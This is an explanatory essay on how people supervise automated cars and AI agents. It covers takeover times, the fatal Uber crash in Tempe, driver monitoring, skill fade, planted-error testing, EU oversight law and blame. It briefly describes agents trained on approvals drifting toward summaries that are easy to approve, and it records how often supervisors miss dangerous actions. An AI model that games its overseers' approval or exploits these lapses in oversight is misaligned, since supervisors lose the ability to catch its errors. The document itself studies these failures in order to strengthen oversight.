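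A short veto period is even less suitable for someone supervising several agents. With four of the 500-action agents, about 70% of alarms would wait more than 30 seconds before the supervisor started to read them. If each action went ahead after 30 seconds, most vetoes would come too late.

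## Taking back control and keeping the skill to do it

A supervisor with thirty seconds to veto an action must notice the alert, find out what the system is doing and decide whether to stop it. In a takeover, when control passes from the system back to the person, the person must take the same steps and then do the rest of the task. Researchers have timed takeovers most closely in automated cars, where a sound, light or vibration signals the driver to resume driving.

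### The steps of a takeover

| Step | The driver | The AI agent's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the request | Sees the alarm |
| Looking | Looks up at the road | Opens the action |
| Understanding | Works out what the other vehicles are doing | Works out what the agent has already changed |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake or steer | Chooses to refuse one action or stop the agent |
| Acting | Brakes or steers | Refuses or stops |
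| Stabilising | Settles into a steady speed and position | Repairs any damage and restarts the work |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a request or hazard appeared. The averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers had very different deadlines. Those who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while those with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. The measured times may therefore be longer than drivers needed.

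In some experiments that varied one condition at a time, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, and drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, warns designers not to rely on averages. In one experiment it cites, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape for reaction times, one driver in twenty needed more than seven seconds.

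*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), breaks takeover time down by step. Sixty people took over in a simulator, and the table shows how long it took 90% of them to reach each step after a highly distracting drive.

| Point reached | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
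| Automated system switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First glance at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many drivers were therefore in control for several seconds before they checked their speed or what was behind them. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds.

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic. Liang and colleagues note that this takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer because the driver has to look in several places and see how things are moving. A driver can spot a car behind with one glance in the mirror, but has to look longer to see that it is catching up. Even then, driving may not be steady. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds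 to stabilise their steering.

Many studies count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Liang and colleagues treat either action as the first conscious input, but a startled driver could do both without understanding the situation.

A longer warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their own lane and let the driver stop watching the road. Under it, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. According to UDV's figures, most drivers can take the wheel in that time, but some would not yet have checked the mirror.

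An AI agent's supervisor can often avoid this pressure by stopping the agent before working out what happened. But stopping can also do harm. If the agent has sent 40 of 100 invoices when it is stopped, restarting it carelessly could send those 40 customers a second invoice. The supervisor needs a record of what the agent has finished before handing the work back or completing it manually.

### The death in Tempe

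On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

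| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that it is about to hit her, but holds back from braking for one second | Is looking down |
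| About 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but nothing alerted her when it began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not use it to make the crash less severe.

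The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The car's own system alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

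The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. That is tight compared with the 2.72-second average, but many of the drivers in that average had been free to look away, whereas Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

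The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and she may have learned from those trips that she could look away. Tiredness from a long watch cannot explain her distraction, because her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road.

Uber had made such behaviour easier. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras, yet in the few reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The company also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

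The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

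A second operator may add less protection than expected. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, when the automation failed to announce a problem, two-person crews missed it as often as people working alone. A second operator could still discourage distractions such as watching television.

### What driver monitoring achieves

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed but require the driver to keep watching, so manufacturers need a way to tell whether the driver is watching. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, compared seven such systems from around 2017. Most inferred attention from the driver's handling of the wheel, although a hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver.

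More cars now use cameras to monitor drivers, but drivers adapt. The U.S. Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who drove over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds, often just by nudging the wheel. As they learned how the warnings worked, they increasingly looked away or took their hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. In 2024 the Institute rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and gave 11 its lowest grade.

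European rules now require monitoring in ordinary driving too. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, the system must warn a driver who looks away from the road for about 3.5 seconds. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires newer driver assistance systems to check that the driver is engaged.

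A 3.5-second limit would have triggered a warning in Tempe about 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator would have had to brake fully within half a second of the warning to stop in time, so the warning alone probably would not have prevented the crash, though it might have reduced the impact speed. The 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip would also have triggered a warning, and under Uber's later system a supervisor would have received a report. Monitoring may therefore do more to change operators' habits than to prevent a crash at the last moment.

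Drivers can also fail to respond while looking at the road, as the test-track drivers who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle did. Researchers know less about takeovers in everyday driving than about those in simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers of partly automated cars take over without any request, so there is no obvious moment to start timing them. It instead measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's disengagement.

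Drivers of partly automated cars still have to step in often. When the American Automobile Association tested such cars in heavy traffic in 2025, it recorded a notable problem about every three miles. These frequent problems may keep drivers alert in traffic, but handling them gives little practice for a rare emergency at high speed.

### How skill fades

Monitoring can keep a supervisor attentive to the task, but taking over also requires skill. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the practice this skill depends on. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn to control a process by acting on it and seeing the results. A supervisor who only monitors rarely does either, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is unusually hard.

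Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors will have had no chance to learn them. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, supports part of this argument. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next step or recognising a failed instrument.

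Manual flying skills can also fade. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann of 126 airline pilots, long-haul pilots flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make many more landings. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, but lack of practice is a plausible explanation.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

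| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' dependence on the AI could explain the fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, so other changes could have contributed. The centres carried out 74% more of these examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Detection with AI was also lower than detection without it had been before the AI was introduced, although such AI has generally raised detection in randomised trials. This suggests that something besides the doctors' reliance on it may have changed, such as the patients or the workload.

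Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability to find adenomas but searched less actively when no AI was marking the screen. This would still harm patients, but reminders to search might correct it faster than retraining. The study is a serious warning, but it does not establish how much skill the doctors lost, if any.

Programmers have similar worries about AI agents. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the coding skills they needed to check the AI's work, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer called one AI proposal "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

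Others were unconcerned. One admitted their skills were fading but said they no longer needed them, and another said AI had helped them learn faster. These are opinions from staff at Anthropic, an AI company, which did not test anyone's skill. A lost skill matters for supervision if checking the work still requires it. A supervisor can forget how to format an invoice without much harm, but has to remember how to tell apart two customers with the same surname.

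### Practice, planted errors and rest

Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six groups. About 70% or more of the studies they surveyed recommended supporting people's thinking or making better use of their surroundings. Fewer than 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role altogether, although that would remove the problem wherever a machine can work safely without a supervisor.

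Handing a task back to the operator for a while, a form of adaptive automation, can reduce passive watching. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation much like the one used in the complacency experiments. Participants detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the automated engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. Detection improved whether participants took over at a set time or only if they had been monitoring poorly.

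The benefit lasted for the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment, which was too short to show how often people would need to repeat it over a full working day. Similarly, in a driving-simulator experiment, drivers who kept watching the road and had practised four routine takeovers reacted 0.55 seconds faster to a critical one. An agent's supervisor could choose message recipients by hand for ten minutes at midday, which would also exercise the judgement needed to spot a wrong one.

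Training can expose people to real failures of the automation instead of only warning them that it may fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, such training improved how people checked a diagnostic aid, and the people who later followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who had checked least. But the experiment had only 24 participants and did not follow them over the following months.

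Practising without help can help people recover lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Since 2013, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner's results suggest that pilots also need to practise the thinking involved in flying, which had faded more than their handling of the controls. An agent's supervisor might therefore gain more from working out what went wrong in an old case than from typing invoices.

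Organisations can also plant known errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people in laboratory searches missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback.

Planting errors also measures how well a supervisor catches mistakes. Suppose an organisation inserts five fake misdirected messages a day among the agent's 500 actions and uses software to stop them from being sent. After 20 working days, a supervisor who caught 60 of the 100 fakes would have an estimated catch rate of 60%, plus or minus about ten percentage points. After one week, with only 25 fakes, the margin would be about 19 points. The fakes have to resemble real mistakes, because a supervisor may catch an absurd address and still miss a plausible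 one. The supervisor also needs to know afterwards which errors were fake, or they may trust the agent too little.

The evidence for rest is old but fairly consistent. In Mackworth's clock tests, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in vigilance. William Helton and Paul Russell reported in 2015 that complete rest restored vigilance better than switching to another task. A tired supervisor may therefore benefit more from a break than from switching to another agent.

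### Does overseeing an agent wear down the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They add that poor supervision could affect how developers train the agents. A tired supervisor may approve a confidently worded summary without checking it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training could make agents produce more summaries that are easy to approve, and supervisors would then check even less.

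Mitchell and her colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. The last column of the table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Remedy | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Ask for the supervisor's own answer first | Reduced over-reliance on wrong advice about meals |
| Better choice of decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone, group related actions, check automatically | An automatic check stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands; little evidence on grouping |
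| Monitoring the supervisor | Track review times and refusals, plant errors | Practice with frequent targets helped in laboratory searches; tracking untested as a remedy |
| Training | Practise unaided, learn which errors to expect | Experience of failures improved checking of a diagnostic aid |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Rest helped in watchkeeping tests |
| Job design | Give the role to competent people who gain nothing from approving | Little direct evidence |

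Except for the automatic check, almost none of this evidence comes from people supervising AI agents, and none of it follows them over months. Two of the remedies are new proposals from the paper. One tracks whether supervisors ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its supervisor tires. No published study has tested either one with people supervising AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy a measure without supervising any better. For example, a supervisor judged on review time could leave each request open longer.

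Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a many-step plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The reply is reasonable, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than new users do, which suggests that at least some people adapt.

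Contrary to another objection, better explanations and logs will not solve the problem alone. They are necessary, but a tired person will still need a break, and an unqualified person will still lack the knowledge to judge an action.

The third is that human supervision will become unnecessary as agents become better aligned, or more reliable at doing what people intend. They answer that no agent will suit everyone perfectly, that training on people's approval can reward outputs that only look good, and that regulations require oversight now. The last point explains why organisations must provide supervision, but it isn't evidence that supervision works. If agents became safe enough, a supervisor who stopped harmless actions could do more harm than good.

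The central claim also groups together changes that may need different remedies. Fatigue should pass with rest, a habit of approving everything might change with feedback, and a lost skill needs practice. There is a strong case that supervising agents causes fatigue and careless habits, but the evidence that months of it erode skill is still mostly indirect.

### What the law asks of a supervisor

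Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
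- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The actual dates depend on the final amendment. An agent that only sends invoices and sorts files would probably not count as high-risk.

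A supervisor can probably meet some of these duties. A stop button is easy to provide, and training can cover what a system does badly. Detecting abnormal behaviour is harder, because with 500 actions a day to monitor, it depends on the alarms, displays and staffing the organisation chooses.

Awareness of automation bias helps only partly. In Skitka's 2000 experiment, people who were taught about the bias followed wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many problems that the automation did not flag. A supervisor could therefore meet the requirement to remain aware of the bias and still make omission errors.

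Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. He warned that such policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. One way to produce that evidence would be to plant errors and check whether the people overseeing the system catch them.

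### Who is to blame

Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had found in 2019 no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology. This describes part of the Tempe case, where Uber disabled the car's emergency braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked the videos, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

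The operator was at fault, because she knew her job was to watch the road and chose to stream a television show. But her fault does not reduce Uber's. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it could foresee that another would, and it had cheap ways to make this less likely or less dangerous.

Courts can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla.

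When an AI agent's supervisor makes a mistake, it helps to ask whether another competent person in the same job would probably have made it too. When Anthropic's testers received a clearly dangerous command among routine requests, 86% approved it. Disciplining an employee who approves such a command after hundreds of harmless ones will do little to stop the next employee from doing the same. A supervisor who ignores a clear and rare warning is more to blame. An organisation that has measured that its supervisors catch 60% of harmful actions, and changes nothing, has accepted that the other 40% will get past them, and it bears much of the responsibility when one does.
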